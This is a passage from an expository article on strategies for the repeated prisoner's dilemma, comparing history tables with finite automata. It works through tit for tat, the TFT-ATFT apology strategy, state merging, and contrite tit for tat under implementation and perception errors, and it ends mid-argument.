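# Repeated-game strategies as finite automata and as tables of recent history

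## Repeated games and two ways to write down a strategy

In a repeated game, the same players play round after round, so each can react to what the others did before. Economists, biologists and computer scientists study repeated games mainly to find out how cooperation can last among parties who would each gain by cheating in any single round. A strategy must specify what to do in a very large number of situations, and researchers commonly write it down in one of two compact forms. The first is a table that lists an action for every possible recent history of play. The second is a finite automaton, a machine with a few internal states, each of which fixes the next action. The two forms are interchangeable for only some strategies, and much of the difference concerns what happens after a player makes a mistake.

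### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

Most of this work uses one game, the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (c) or to defect (d). With the usual numbers, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in his 1984 book on cooperation, the payoffs are as follows, the row player's first:

| | Co-player plays c | Co-player plays d |
|---|---|---|
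| **Player plays c** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player plays d** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the co-player cooperates, defecting brings 5 and cooperating brings 3. If the co-player defects, defecting brings 1 and cooperating brings 0. Defecting brings more either way, so two players who each follow their own interest get 1 apiece when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. When the game repeats, players cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other, because alternating between 5 and 0 averages 2.5, which is less than 3.

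The repeated prisoner's dilemma is about as old as the game itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in early 1950. If both players know which round is the last, then by a well-known argument rational players never cooperate. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so they defect there. That makes the round before it effectively the last, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first. Theorists therefore usually assume that there is no known last round. They either let the game run forever and compare average payoffs per round, or give it a fixed chance of continuing after each round.

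An action profile is the list of all players' actions in one round, with the focal player's first, so cd means "I cooperated, you defected". A history is the sequence of profiles so far. In the standard definition, a strategy is a function σ: H → A from the set H of all possible histories to the player's set of actions A (Burkov and Chaib-draa, 2018, *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games*). Each round can turn out in four ways, so there are 4^t possible histories after t rounds. A complete strategy for a ten-round game therefore specifies 349,525 actions, one for the opening and one for every history of one to nine rounds.

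The definition covers every possible history, including those that the strategy itself rules out. A player who intends always to cooperate still needs an entry for what to do after defecting, which matters if the player defects by mistake.

### The history table

The simplest way to shrink such a plan is to ignore everything except the last m rounds. The result is a memory-m strategy, which can be written as a history table with one row for each possible history of the last m rounds and one action in each row. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2017) define the class this way in *K-Memory Strategies in Repeated Games*. Others, including the game theorist Ben-Porath, call this "bounded recall".

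With n players and two actions, one round can turn out in 2^n ways and m rounds in 2^(nm) ways, which gives the number of rows. Each row can hold c or d regardless of what the other rows hold, so there are 2^(2^(nm)) different tables. For two players:

| Rounds covered (m) | Rows | Possible tables |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 3 | 64 | about 1.84 × 10^19 |

Each extra round of memory multiplies the number of rows by four and raises the number of tables to the fourth power. More players or more actions also increase both numbers. Three players with a memory of two rounds need 64 rows. Szabó and Fáth (2007), in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, give the general number of tables for Q actions, N players and a memory of M rounds as Q^(Q^(NM)). Going from two actions to three increases the number of two-player tables that cover a single round from 16 to 19,683.

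The best-known memory-one strategy is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the co-player's previous action. It won both of the computer tournaments that Axelrod organised. A useful companion is win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if the two players did the same thing in the last round and defects if they did different things. As tables they look like this:

| Last round | Tit for tat | Win-stay, lose-shift |
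|---|---|---|
| cc | c | c |
| cd | d | d |
| dc | c | d |
| dd | d | c |

A memory-m strategy also needs instructions for its first m rounds, because a table of this kind has no rows for histories shorter than m rounds. Tit for tat opens with c.

Its column has redundant entries. The rows cc and dc agree, as do cd and dd, because a tit for tat player's own last action doesn't affect the next one. This redundancy grows quickly with m. Tit for two tats, a more forgiving variant that defects only after the other player defects twice in a row, needs a table with 16 rows, 4 with d and 12 with c, although the rule can be stated in half a sentence.

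How many rounds does a given strategy need? Gaffney, Harper and Knight (2019), in *Memory depth of finite state machine strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, call the answer its memory depth: the smallest n for which the strategy would play in the same way if it had access to the last n rounds only. Tit for tat has depth one and tit for two tats depth two. A player who cooperates whenever the co-player has cooperated in at least half of all rounds so far has infinite depth, and no history table will hold that rule. (No finite machine will either, since the gap between the number of cooperations and the number of defections can grow without limit.)

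Tables are convenient to analyse because, if a co-player's next action depends only on the last k rounds, those rounds are all one needs to know to plan against that co-player. Chen et al. draw a graph with one point for each k-round history and arrows for the moves still open to the player facing the strategy, then look for the most profitable loop. They prove that in an infinitely repeated game some best reply to a memory-k strategy is itself a memory-k strategy, and that for every k there are cases in which no shorter memory is enough.

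### The machine

Ioannou (2013), in *Coevolution Of Finite Automata With Errors*, credits Aumann's *Survey of repeated games* (1981) with the idea of using finite automata to represent players' strategies. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, cites the same survey and mentions unpublished notes in which Marschak and McGuire suggested automata as a model of bounded rationality in economics. According to Ioannou, the first application was Neyman's 1985 study of a finitely repeated game in which players could use only machines with a limited number of states.

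Rubinstein's players use the kind of machine that Edward Moore described in 1956 in a paper on "sequential machines". It has four parts:

- a finite set of states, Q;
- a starting state, q⁰, which is one of them;
- an output function, λ: Q → {c, d}, which gives the action for each state;
- a transition function, μ: Q × {c, d} → Q, which gives the next state from the current state and the co-player's action.

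In round t, the machine is in some state q and the player takes the action λ(q). If the co-player takes action s, the machine moves to state μ(q, s), which determines the player's action in round t + 1. The past affects each of the player's actions only through the machine's state in that round.

Tit for tat needs two states, here called C and D after the actions that go with them:

| State | Action | Next state if co-player plays c | Next state if co-player plays d |
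|---|---|---|---|
| C (start) | c | C | D |
| D | d | C | D |

Papers usually draw this as a transition diagram. Each state is a circle with its action written inside or underneath, and a short arrow or the word "start" marks the starting state. Two arrows leave every circle, one labelled c and one labelled d. The label is the action the *co-player* has just taken (readers often take it for the player's own), and the arrow points to the state for the next round. If the state stays the same, the arrow is a loop. In the diagram for tit for tat, C has a loop labelled c and an arrow labelled d to D, while D has a loop labelled d and an arrow labelled c to C. Against a co-player who plays c, d, d, c, the machine passes through C, C, D, D, C, so the player's first five actions are c, c, d, d, c. Win-stay, lose-shift has the same two circles, but both loops are labelled c and both arrows between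 the circles are labelled d.

A state represents a whole class of histories. Burkov and Chaib-draa give the example of two tit for tat players after the history cc, cc and after the history dc, cd, cc. The players will respond identically to anything that happens after either history, so one state can serve for both. Any history table can be turned into a machine by treating each row as a state. A standard procedure from automata theory then merges the rows that lead to the same future behaviour until no smaller machine behaves the same way. This procedure reduces tit for tat from four states to two.

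The saving can be much larger. Another of Rubinstein's examples is a player who cooperates until the co-player defects, then defects for three rounds regardless, and then returns to cooperation. This takes four states, one for cooperation and one for each round of punishment. A table for the same behaviour needs 64 rows. It has to cover three rounds because only the player's own last three actions show whether the punishment is complete (ddd) or has one round to go (cdd). Half of those rows describe situations that arise only if a player makes a mistake. Gaffney and co-authors warn against generalising from such comparisons, though. Memory depth is not closely related to the number of states, and for many machines it is infinite.

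The number of states a strategy needs also depends on a convention. In the machines that Gaffney and colleagues study, actions are attached to transitions rather than states, so the reply depends on both the current state and the co-player's last action. Tit for tat then needs only one state, with two loops, "reply to c with c" and "reply to d with d". The convention matters when the number of states is used to measure complexity, as in Rubinstein's work, where each state has a small cost. The counts that follow are for Moore machines.

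When two finite machines play each other without errors, play eventually cycles. A machine with p states and one with q states can form only p × q pairs of states, so some pair must recur within p × q + 1 rounds, and play repeats from there. The long-run average payoff is the average over the cycle. For example, when win-stay, lose-shift opens with d against ordinary tit for tat, the profiles are dc, dd, cd and then dc again, with win-stay, lose-shift's action listed first. Its payoffs are 5, 1 and 0. Both players average 2, and they never reach mutual cooperation.

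### What the machine reads, and two kinds of error

In Rubinstein's definition, the transition function takes the current state and only the co-player's action. Burkov and Chaib-draa's takes the current state and the whole action profile, so in a two-player game four arrows leave each state, labelled cc, cd, dc and dd.

As long as players carry out their strategies perfectly, it makes no difference to play whether a machine reads the full action profile or only the opponent's action, because the state already fixes the player's own action. Small machines also match small tables exactly. A machine with one state that cooperates (C) and one that defects (D) has four arrows, two from each state. Each arrow can go to either state, and either state can be the starting one, which makes 32 machines. The player's own last action reveals the state, so the four arrows correspond to the four rows of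 a memory-one table, and the 32 machines to the 16 possible tables with two possible openings each. Some of these machines play identically. If a machine starts in C and both arrows from C return to C, it never reaches D, and the arrows from D are never used. Four machines therefore always cooperate, and four others always defect. Removing the six duplicates leaves the 26 strategies that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bruce Linster used in his simulations in the 1990s.

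This match fails when players make mistakes. An implementation error occurs when a player takes the opposite action to the one the strategy prescribes, and everyone sees the action actually taken. Without errors, the table with c in rows cc and cd, d in rows dc and dd, and c as the opening is one of the four versions of "always cooperate". After a single error, the player's last action is d, so the table prescribes d again, and the player keeps defecting until a second error. A one-state machine for "always cooperate" returns to c immediately after an error.

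Win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that people use in models, shows the same thing. Suppose two such players are cooperating and the first defects by accident, so that the profile is dc. The table prescribes d after dc. The first player's two-state machine was in C, and because the co-player played c, it stays in C and prescribes c. The two forms were equivalent before the mistake but now give opposite instructions. If both players follow the table, the profiles run dc, dd, cc. If both follow machines that read only the co-player's action, they run dc, cd, dd, cc. Before cooperation returns, the player who slipped gets payoffs of 5 and 1 with the table, and 5, 0 and 1 with the machines.

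Letting the transition function read the whole profile fixes this. Win-stay, lose-shift needs no additional states. From both circles, the arrows labelled cc and dd lead to C, and those labelled cd and dc lead to D. Other strategies do need more states. Murase and Baek (2019), in *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas*, convert tables into machines with and without the transitions that errors cause. Leaving those transitions out usually makes the machine smaller and easier to interpret, but loses some of what the table prescribes after the player's own mistakes. Keeping them allows the original table to be rebuilt from the machine. Ioannou draws a similar distinction between definitions. A transition function that reads only the co-player's action suits a plan that covers only circumstances consistent with following it, while a strategy in the full game-theoretic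 sense needs the whole profile. Either kind of function works for tit for tat, because its next move never depends on the player's own last action.

The other kind of mistake is a perception error, or misperception, in which a player acts as intended but someone misreads the action. In Ioannou's formal version, an implementation error with probability ε flips the action that the output function returns, while a perception error with probability δ flips the co-player's action before it enters the transition function. A tit for tat player whose co-player has just cooperated will then cooperate with probability 1 − δ − ε + 2εδ. The last term is included because two errors at once cancel out. If both error rates are 2 per cent, this probability is 96.08 per cent.

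The more important difference is that both players have the same record of play after an implementation error, and a strategy can use that record to recover, whereas after a misperception their records differ. If Alice cooperates and Bob reads it as defection, Alice looks up her next action in row cc while Bob looks up his in row cd, and neither can tell from that round that something went wrong.

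For two tit for tat players, either kind of error is enough to do lasting damage. If one player accidentally defects from mutual cooperation, the co-player defects in the next round, just as the first player returns to c, and the two then alternate between dc and cd until another error occurs. The long-run average payoff is the same for any positive error rate, however small. Each player's action copies the co-player's previous action, with a small chance of a flip. Over a long enough chain of copies, the flips make c and d equally likely, and the two players' current actions are independent because they come from separate chains. Each of the four profiles therefore occurs a quarter of the time, and the average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25, the same as if both players tossed coins. Without errors it is 3.

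## Tit for tat with an apology: sixteen rows reduced to four states

When two tit for tat players make occasional mistakes, they earn a quarter less than they would by steady cooperation. Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, looked for a strategy that avoids this loss and still can't be exploited. They set three requirements and checked all 65,536 memory-two tables against them, instead of running a tournament. The strategy they found is easier to understand as a machine with four states than as a table with sixteen rows, though the machine leaves out part of what the player has to do after a mistake.

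### The three requirements

The requirements concern long-run average payoffs when each player takes the wrong action with a small probability e, and e shrinks towards zero.

- A strategy is *efficient* if two players who both use it earn an average payoff that approaches that of mutual cooperation, which is 3 with the usual numbers.
- It is *defensible* if no co-player can draw the player into a repeating sequence of rounds in which the co-player earns more in total.
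- It is *distinguishing* if the player earns more than a co-player who always cooperates, by a margin that doesn't vanish as e goes to zero.

The last requirement, though it looks unfriendly, helps keep defectors out of a population of many players. Tit for tat players and unconditional cooperators do equally well against each other, so a population of tit for tat players can drift by chance into one of unconditional cooperators, which defectors can then invade. A strategy that takes advantage of unconditional cooperators stops this drift.

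Tit for tat is defensible because it repeats each of the co-player's defections one round later. Over any repeating sequence, both players therefore defect equally often, and the player's 5-point leads from rounds of dc cancel the co-player's 5-point leads from rounds of cd. But tit for tat is neither efficient nor distinguishing. Win-stay, lose-shift is efficient and distinguishing but not defensible. Against a co-player who always defects, it alternates between c and d and averages 0.5, while the defector averages 3. Yi and colleagues found that no memory-one table meets all three requirements.

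The test of the memory-two tables was mostly linear algebra. When two memory-two players meet, their strategies and the error rate fix the probability of moving from each of the 16 two-round histories to each other one. The principal eigenvector of that 16 × 16 matrix gives the share of time the players spend in each history. Checking whether a table is efficient and distinguishing takes only two such calculations, one with the table against itself and one against unconditional cooperation. The few tables that passed then played against an unconditional defector and, after that, against every memory-two table from every starting position. The last test also covers co-players with longer memories or random moves, because some memory-two table can reproduce any repeating sequence such a co-player could produce. Four tables survived, and they differ in only two rows.

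An efficient and defensible strategy is also a Nash equilibrium against itself when errors are rare. The two players' payoffs average at most 3 in any round. A co-player who switches to another strategy can't earn more than the player does, and so can't earn more than 3, which the co-player would already earn by keeping to the original strategy.

### The sixteen rows

With two rounds of memory, each row can be named by four letters. The first two are the player's own last two actions and the other two are the co-player's, with the older action first in each pair. For example, row cdcc means the player cooperated and then defected while the co-player cooperated twice. The table below shows the player's own last two actions on the left and the co-player's along the top. Bold type marks the five rows that differ from tit for tat.

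| Own last two actions | cc | cd | dc | dd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **cc** | c | d | c | d |
| **cd** | **d** | **c** | c | d |
| **dc** | c | d | c | **c** |
| **dd** | **d** | **c** | c | d |

In the five bold rows, the player does the opposite of what the co-player did last. Yi and colleagues call this behaviour anti-tit-for-tat, and the whole strategy TFT-ATFT. The player normally plays tit for tat, switches to the opposite after noticing their own mistake, and switches back once both players have cooperated or once the co-player has defected twice in a row while the player cooperated.

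A player needs at least two rounds of memory to tell whether it has departed from tit for tat. Its latest action should equal the co-player's action one round earlier, so it has to compare the second letter of the row with the third. If they differ, it has departed.

Yi and colleagues show why each row has to be as it is. The eight rows in which the second and third letters match must copy tit for tat, which keeps the strategy defensible. For the other rows, suppose that Alice and Bob both use the strategy and that Alice defects by mistake during mutual cooperation. This puts her in row cdcc, and Bob is about to punish her. If she cooperated, the two would start to alternate like ordinary tit for tat players, so this row must be d. Both defect, which brings her to ddcd. Another d would lock them into mutual defection, so this row must be c. She cooperates while Bob defects, which brings her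 to dcdd. A d here would start the alternation again, so she cooperates a second time and reaches ccdc. This row must also be c, because a d would take her back to cdcc.

The four surviving tables differ only in rows cdcd and dcdc, which matter when both players slip in the same round. This happens with probability e². If cdcd held d, both players would move to dddd, where they would keep defecting, because that row must hold d to prevent an unconditional defector from exploiting the strategy. If dcdc held d, the players would return to cdcd and cycle between the two rows. With c in both rows, they cooperate again in the next round.

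The player defects in the two remaining rows. Row ddcc comes up when the co-player hasn't reacted to a defection, and playing d there lets the player keep exploiting an unconditional cooperator. In row ccdd the player has cooperated twice against two defections, and playing c there would let the co-player defect forever without retaliation.

The full recovery from one mistake by Alice runs as follows.

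| Round | Profile (Alice first) | Alice's row afterwards | Her next action | Bob's row afterwards | His next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mistake) | dc | cdcc | d | cccd | d |
| 2 | dd | ddcd | c | cddd | d |
| 3 | cd | dcdd | c | dddc | c |
| 4 | cc | ccdc | c | dccc | c |
| 5 | cc | cccc | c | cccc | c |

Alice earns 5, 1 and 0 in the first three rounds and Bob earns 0, 1 and 5. Each gets 6 where steady cooperation would have brought 9, and neither ends up ahead. Win-stay, lose-shift recovers one round sooner, but the player who slipped keeps the gain. (The path as Murase and Baek print it goes straight from ddcd to ccdc. That step is impossible, because the player's latest action in ddcd is d, and it has to appear as the older action in the next row. The missing row is dcdd.)

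Two mistakes close together can still lead to mutual defection, as happens if Alice slips again in round 3. One more mistake is enough to end it. If Alice cooperates by accident, her row becomes dcdd and Bob's becomes dddc. The entry for both rows is c, so cooperation resumes at once. Because it takes two mistakes to start mutual defection and only one to end it, the share of time lost goes to zero as e does.

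Yi and colleagues also simulated a population containing TFT-ATFT and the 16 memory-one strategies. Strategies with above-average earnings became more common, and errors occurred at a rate of 1 per cent. TFT-ATFT took over virtually the whole population from 99.3 per cent of the 4,854 starting mixtures. Yi and colleagues lacked the computing power to add the other memory-two strategies, so the simulation included no rival with a memory as long as TFT-ATFT's.

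The analysis assumes that both players see every action correctly. After a misperception, their records differ for only two rounds, but by then they may be stuck alternating between cooperation and defection, or both defecting. Yi and colleagues conclude that cooperation still returns as long as misperceptions are much rarer than the implementation errors that get the players out of these patterns.

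### Merging the rows

The derivation explains each row, but somebody who was handed only the table would struggle to find the rule behind it. Merging the rows brings it out, and the procedure that Murase and Baek use has three steps:

1. Treat every row as a state, and sort the rows into two groups according to the action they prescribe.
2. For each row, find out which group contains the next row if the co-player cooperates, and which contains it if the co-player defects. Split any group whose members give different answers.
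3. Repeat step 2 with the new groups until no group splits.

The groups that remain are the states of the machine. The next row keeps the newer action of each pair and adds the one just played. The player's new action is the table's entry for the current row. The entry for row cdcd, for example, is c, so the player's own pair changes from cd to dc. The co-player's pair changes from cd to dc or dd, depending on whether the co-player plays c or d.

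Nine rows of TFT-ATFT prescribe c and seven prescribe d. For each row, the table below gives the two possible next rows, and the "Groups" column lists the actions those two rows prescribe.

| Row | Action | Next row after c | Next row after d | Groups | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cccc | c | cccc | cccd | c, d | 0 |
| ccdc | c | cccc | cccd | c, d | 0 |
| dccc | c | cccc | cccd | c, d | 0 |
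| dcdc | c | cccc | cccd | c, d | 0 |
| cddc | c | dccc | dccd | c, d | 0 |
| dddc | c | dccc | dccd | c, d | 0 |
| dcdd | c | ccdc | ccdd | c, d | 0 |
| cdcd | c | dcdc | dcdd | c, c | 5 |
| ddcd | c | dcdc | dcdd | c, c | 5 |
| cccd | d | cddc | cddd | c, d | 1 |
| ccdd | d | cddc | cddd | c, d | 1 |
| dccd | d | cddc | cddd | c, d | 1 |
| cddd | d | dddc | dddd | c, d | 1 |
| dddd | d | dddc | dddd | c, d | 1 |
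| cdcc | d | ddcc | ddcd | d, c | 4 |
| ddcc | d | ddcc | ddcd | d, c | 4 |

In the first round of splitting, cdcd and ddcd leave the cooperating group, because the player will cooperate next time whatever the co-player does now. Rows cdcc and ddcc leave the defecting group, because their reactions are the reverse of tit for tat, which makes four groups. In the second round, all seven rows of the largest group lead to that same group after c and to the five-row defecting group after d. The rows within each of the other groups also lead to the same groups as one another, so nothing splits and the procedure stops. Each state's number is the smallest in its group when the rows are read as binary numbers, with c as 0 and d as 1. For example, cdcc is 0100, or 4.

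The procedure has to end, because groups only ever split and there are only 16 rows. Murase and Baek add that the result is always the same, whatever the order in which one compares the rows. Two rows end up in different groups exactly when some sequence of actions by the co-player would lead the player to act differently after one row than after the other. Whether such a sequence exists depends on the strategy and not on the order of the work. (The reverse conversion can fail: contrite tit for tat, for example, is a small machine that no finite table can copy.)

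### What the four states show

| State | Rows merged | Action | Next state if co-player plays c | Next state if co-player plays d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | c | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | d | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | d | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | c | 0 | 0 |

States 0 and 1 form the two-state machine for tit for tat, and no arrow leads from them to state 4 or 5. A player who starts in state 0 and makes no mistakes therefore plays tit for tat forever, whatever the co-player does. The table implies the same thing, but a reader would have to follow 32 transitions to see it.

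The player reaches states 4 and 5 only through its own mistake. In state 4, it keeps defecting as long as the co-player cooperates. Once the co-player defects, the player moves to state 5, cooperates, and returns to state 0 whatever the co-player does. This cooperation is the apology. A co-player who defects against it gets 5 to the player's 0, which makes up for the round of the mistake. Murase and Baek describe the step from state 5 to state 0 as accepting the co-player's punishment.

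The verbal rule from Yi and colleagues has a special condition for a co-player who defects twice in a row against cooperation. The machine doesn't need one, because after the apology the player is back in state 0, and another defection moves them to state 1 as usual.

The requirements are also easy to check on the machine. As long as the player makes no further mistake, any endless sequence of play must follow loops in the four-state diagram, which has just four simple ones. The player can stay in 0, with both cooperating, or stay in 1, with both defecting. Going from 0 to 1 and back gives one round of cd and one of dc, so the players remain level. If the player stays in 4, the player gets 5 and the co-player gets 0 in every round. No loop favours the co-player, so the strategy is defensible.

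The loop at state 4 also makes the strategy distinguishing. Against an unconditional cooperator, the player starts exploiting after its own mistake and stops after the next mistake by either side. It therefore spends about one round in three in state 4 and two in three in state 0. With the usual payoffs, the player averages about 3.67 per round and the unconditional cooperator about 2.

Yi and colleagues found the same structure in the graph of all 16 rows. They conclude that Alice can announce her strategy without any risk of being exploited, because Bob can't lead her into the states where she forgives.

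### The arrows that the small machine lacks

The procedure above follows only transitions in which the player does what the table prescribes. A player in state 0 cooperates, so state 0 has arrows for cc and cd but not for dc or dd. The machine therefore has no transition for an accidental defection, which is the situation the strategy is meant to handle.

Filling the gap with the co-player's action alone would make things worse, because the machine would never enter states 4 and 5, and TFT-ATFT would behave like tit for tat even when players make mistakes. If Alice defected by mistake while Bob cooperated, her machine would stay in state 0. Bob would then defect while she cooperated, and the two would begin to alternate. Murase and Baek instead add one dashed arrow to their diagram, from state 0 to state 4, for the accidental defection. When both players use the strategy, this is the only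 error transition whose probability is proportional to e rather than to a higher power of it.

To keep everything in the table, one has to run the procedure with four arrows for each row, one for each action profile, including those that arise from the player's own mistakes. State 0 then splits into two states, and so does state 1. The fuller machine has six:

| State | Rows merged | Action | cc | cd | dc | dd |
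|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | c | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 11 | 1 (dcdd) | c | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 1 | 3 | d | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 7 | 2 (cddd, dddd) | d | 0 | 11 | 0 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | d | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | c | 0 | 11 | 0 | 7 |

States 1 and 7 both prescribe defection and lead to the same behaviour as long as the player defects. They differ when the player cooperates by accident and the co-player defects. From state 1, the player goes back to defecting. From state 7, which follows a round of mutual defection, the player moves to state 11 and cooperates again. A single mistake can therefore end a run of mutual defection, but the four-state machine does not include this path. States 0 and 11 differ in a similar way. An accidental defection in state 0 leads to state 4 and another defection, while after one in state 11 the player resumes cooperation.

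We can rebuild the original table from the six states by following pairs of arrows. Row dcdd, for instance, stands for a round of dd followed by a round of cd. From any of the six states, these two arrows lead to state 11, which prescribes c. The same method works for every other row because two rounds determine the state reached, whatever the starting state.

### Counting the strategies that remain

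After any history h, a player's plan for the rest of the game under a strategy σ is itself a strategy, usually written σ|h. After any further history h′, σ|h gives the action that σ gives after h followed by h′. Kalai and Stanford (1988), in *Finite Rationality and Interpersonal Complexity in Repeated Games*, define the complexity of σ as the number of distinct strategies σ|h over all possible histories h. They show that this number, which is defined without reference to machines, equals the number of states in the smallest machine that can carry out σ.

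If a machine is in the same state after two histories, the player will behave identically from then on, so a machine needs at least one state for each distinct continuation. A machine with exactly that many states can use the continuations themselves as states. In state σ|h, it plays the first action of σ|h, and after a profile a it moves to the continuation that follows h and a. This transition doesn't depend on which history is used to represent the state, because two histories with the same continuation still have the same one after the same profile is added to both.

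Tit for tat can face infinitely many histories, but after any of them only two plans are possible, either tit for tat starting with c or tit for tat starting with d. Gossner, Hernández and Peretz (2016), in *The complexity of interacting automata*, credit the result to both Neyman and Kalai and Stanford, and regard it as the foundation for measuring a strategy's complexity by the size of its machine.

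The number of states in TFT-ATFT depends on which histories and futures are included. The counts here assume that the player opens as if two rounds of mutual cooperation had just taken place. Kalai and Stanford include all histories, even those in which the player departed from the plan, and their continuations also specify what to do after future departures. This gives six states. In *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, Neyman proves a version for machines that read only the other players' actions. It covers only histories consistent with the player's own strategy, and it treats two strategies as the same if they always produce the same play. TFT-ATFT then has two states, because it plays exactly like tit for tat when the player makes no mistakes. The four-state machine allows for mistakes the player has already made, but not for future ones.

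In *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998), Rubinstein explains why theorists would use the narrower kind of machine. To check that two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, one needs to know only how each player behaves after histories that fit that player's own plan. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the strategies must be an equilibrium after every history, including those that no player intended, so checking it requires the complete plan. For a strategy meant to repair the player's own mistakes, six is therefore the relevant size, and the four-state machine is better seen as an explanation of how the strategy works.

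Kalai and Stanford also showed that little is lost by considering only finite machines. When players value later payoffs less, these machines can come as close as one likes to the payoffs of any subgame-perfect equilibrium, if one accepts that a player might gain a tiny amount by deviating.

### Two more strategies with sixteen rows

In the first round of splitting, the 12 cooperating rows of tit for two tats divide into eight in which the co-player has just cooperated and four in which the co-player has just defected for the first time. A further defection moves the player from those four rows to punishment, but not from the other eight. Nothing splits after that, and three states remain:

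| State | Action | Next state if co-player plays c | Next state if co-player plays d |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defection last round | c | none | one |
| One defection | c | none | two |
| Two or more in a row | d | none | two |

The machine is a counter that stops at two and goes back to zero whenever the co-player cooperates. As the first two lines show, a co-player can exploit it by alternating between d and c, which keeps the counter moving between zero and one. The co-player is never punished and earns 5 and 3 while the player earns 0 and 3. Yi and colleagues show that a co-player can also exploit it without trying to. Against win-stay, lose-shift, tit for two tats can fall into a cycle of cd, cd, dd and dc, earning 6 points every four rounds while the co-player earns 11. The strategy is efficient, since a single accidental defection has no consequences, but it isn't defensible. It isn't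 distinguishing either, because two players who both cooperate almost all the time earn almost the same.

The all-or-none strategies take their name from *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas* (Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2014), which studies groups whose members react to what they observed in the previous round. An all-or-none player cooperates only if everyone did the same thing, whether that was cooperating or defecting. With two players and one round of memory, this is win-stay, lose-shift. AON2, which looks back two rounds, cooperates only if the players' actions matched in both. It therefore prescribes c in four rows (cccc, cdcd, dcdc and dddd) and d in the other 12.

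This time the defecting group splits in two. In four of its rows the players matched in the last round but not in the one before, so one more match restores cooperation. In the other eight they didn't match in the last round, so the player will defect in the following round too. Three states remain again, and they form a counter of consecutive matching rounds. After one accidental defection, two AON2 players go through dc, dd, dd and then cc. Against an unconditional defector, AON2 cooperates every third round, earning 0, 1 and 1 in each cycle while the defector earns 5, 1 and 1. AON2 is efficient and distinguishing, but not defensible.

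The three strategies start from tables of the same size, but they differ in how many states the player's own mistakes add to the machine.

| Strategy | Rows with c | Rows with d | States without the player's own mistakes | States with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for two tats | 12 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| AON2 | 4 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| TFT-ATFT | 9 | 7 | 4 | 6 |

Tit for two tats needs nothing extra to handle its player's mistakes, because the player's own actions never affect what comes next. AON2 needs extra arrows but no extra states, since a mistake only changes whether the actions in that round match, and the counter already handles both cases. Only TFT-ATFT has a separate response to its player's mistakes, which requires two more states.

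## Contrite tit for tat and grim trigger: machines that finite tables cannot copy

Any history table can become a finite machine whose states are the table's rows, plus at most a few more for the opening rounds (five for a two-round table). But some machines with only two or three states behave in ways that no table can match, however many rounds it covers. Two well-known examples are contrite tit for tat, which makes up for its player's own mistakes, and grim trigger, which never returns to cooperation after a defection.

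### Contrite tit for tat

The economist Robert Sugden proposed contrite tit for tat in his 1986 book *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare*. It repairs the damage of an accidental defection, as TFT-ATFT does, but by keeping track of who is at fault. Each player has a "standing", which is good at the start and can turn bad. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, give the rules for changing it:

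- A player who cooperates is in good standing after the round.
- A player who defects is in bad standing after the round, with one exception. If the player was in good standing and the co-player was in bad standing, the defection counts as justified and the player's standing stays good.

A contrite player defects when it is in good standing and its co-player is in bad standing, and otherwise cooperates. Each player can be in good or bad standing, so there are four states. In the table below, the player's own standing comes first.

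| State | Action | After cc | After cd | After dc | After dd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good, good | c | good, good | good, bad | bad, good | bad, bad |
| good, bad | d | good, good | good, bad | good, good | good, bad |
| bad, good | c | good, good | good, good | bad, good | bad, good |
| bad, bad | c | good, good | good, bad | bad, good | bad, bad |

The first and last rows agree in every column, so the merging procedure combines them. Three states remain: the players are even, the co-player is at fault, or the player is at fault.

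If Alice and Bob both use contrite tit for tat and Alice defects by mistake, she is at fault, so she cooperates in the next round while Bob defects. His defection is justified, so she does not retaliate, and both cooperate from then on. The profiles are dc, cd, cc. Alice earns 5 and then 0, and Bob earns 0 and then 5, so each loses one point compared with steady cooperation. With TFT-ATFT, each player loses three points during recovery.

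A contrite player who makes no mistakes plays exactly like tit for tat, so the strategy is defensible as well as efficient. It isn't distinguishing, because a player who makes a mistake against an unconditional cooperator goes straight back to cooperating.

Boerlijst and colleagues tested contrite tit for tat in simulated populations where new strategies appeared at random and spread if they earned more than average. The strategies could react to both players' last actions and standings. Of 100 runs that started with unconditional defectors and a payoff of 5.5 for defecting alone, 79 ended with contrite tit for tat or close variants. When that payoff was 3.5, 71 did. These runs somewhat favour the strategy, since every player automatically had a record of standings. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that contrition restored cooperation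 faster than generosity when the other players had already adapted to mistakes, but generosity worked very well when they had not.

Contrite tit for tat copes badly with misperception. If Alice misreads Bob's cooperation as a defection, she defects and believes she is justified. Bob thinks she is at fault and defects in the next round, which she sees as unprovoked. The two then alternate between dc and cd, averaging 2.5 each.

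### Why no table is long enough

Take any number m, and suppose that a table covering the last m rounds could reproduce contrite tit for tat. Now compare two histories, both of which begin with the players even:

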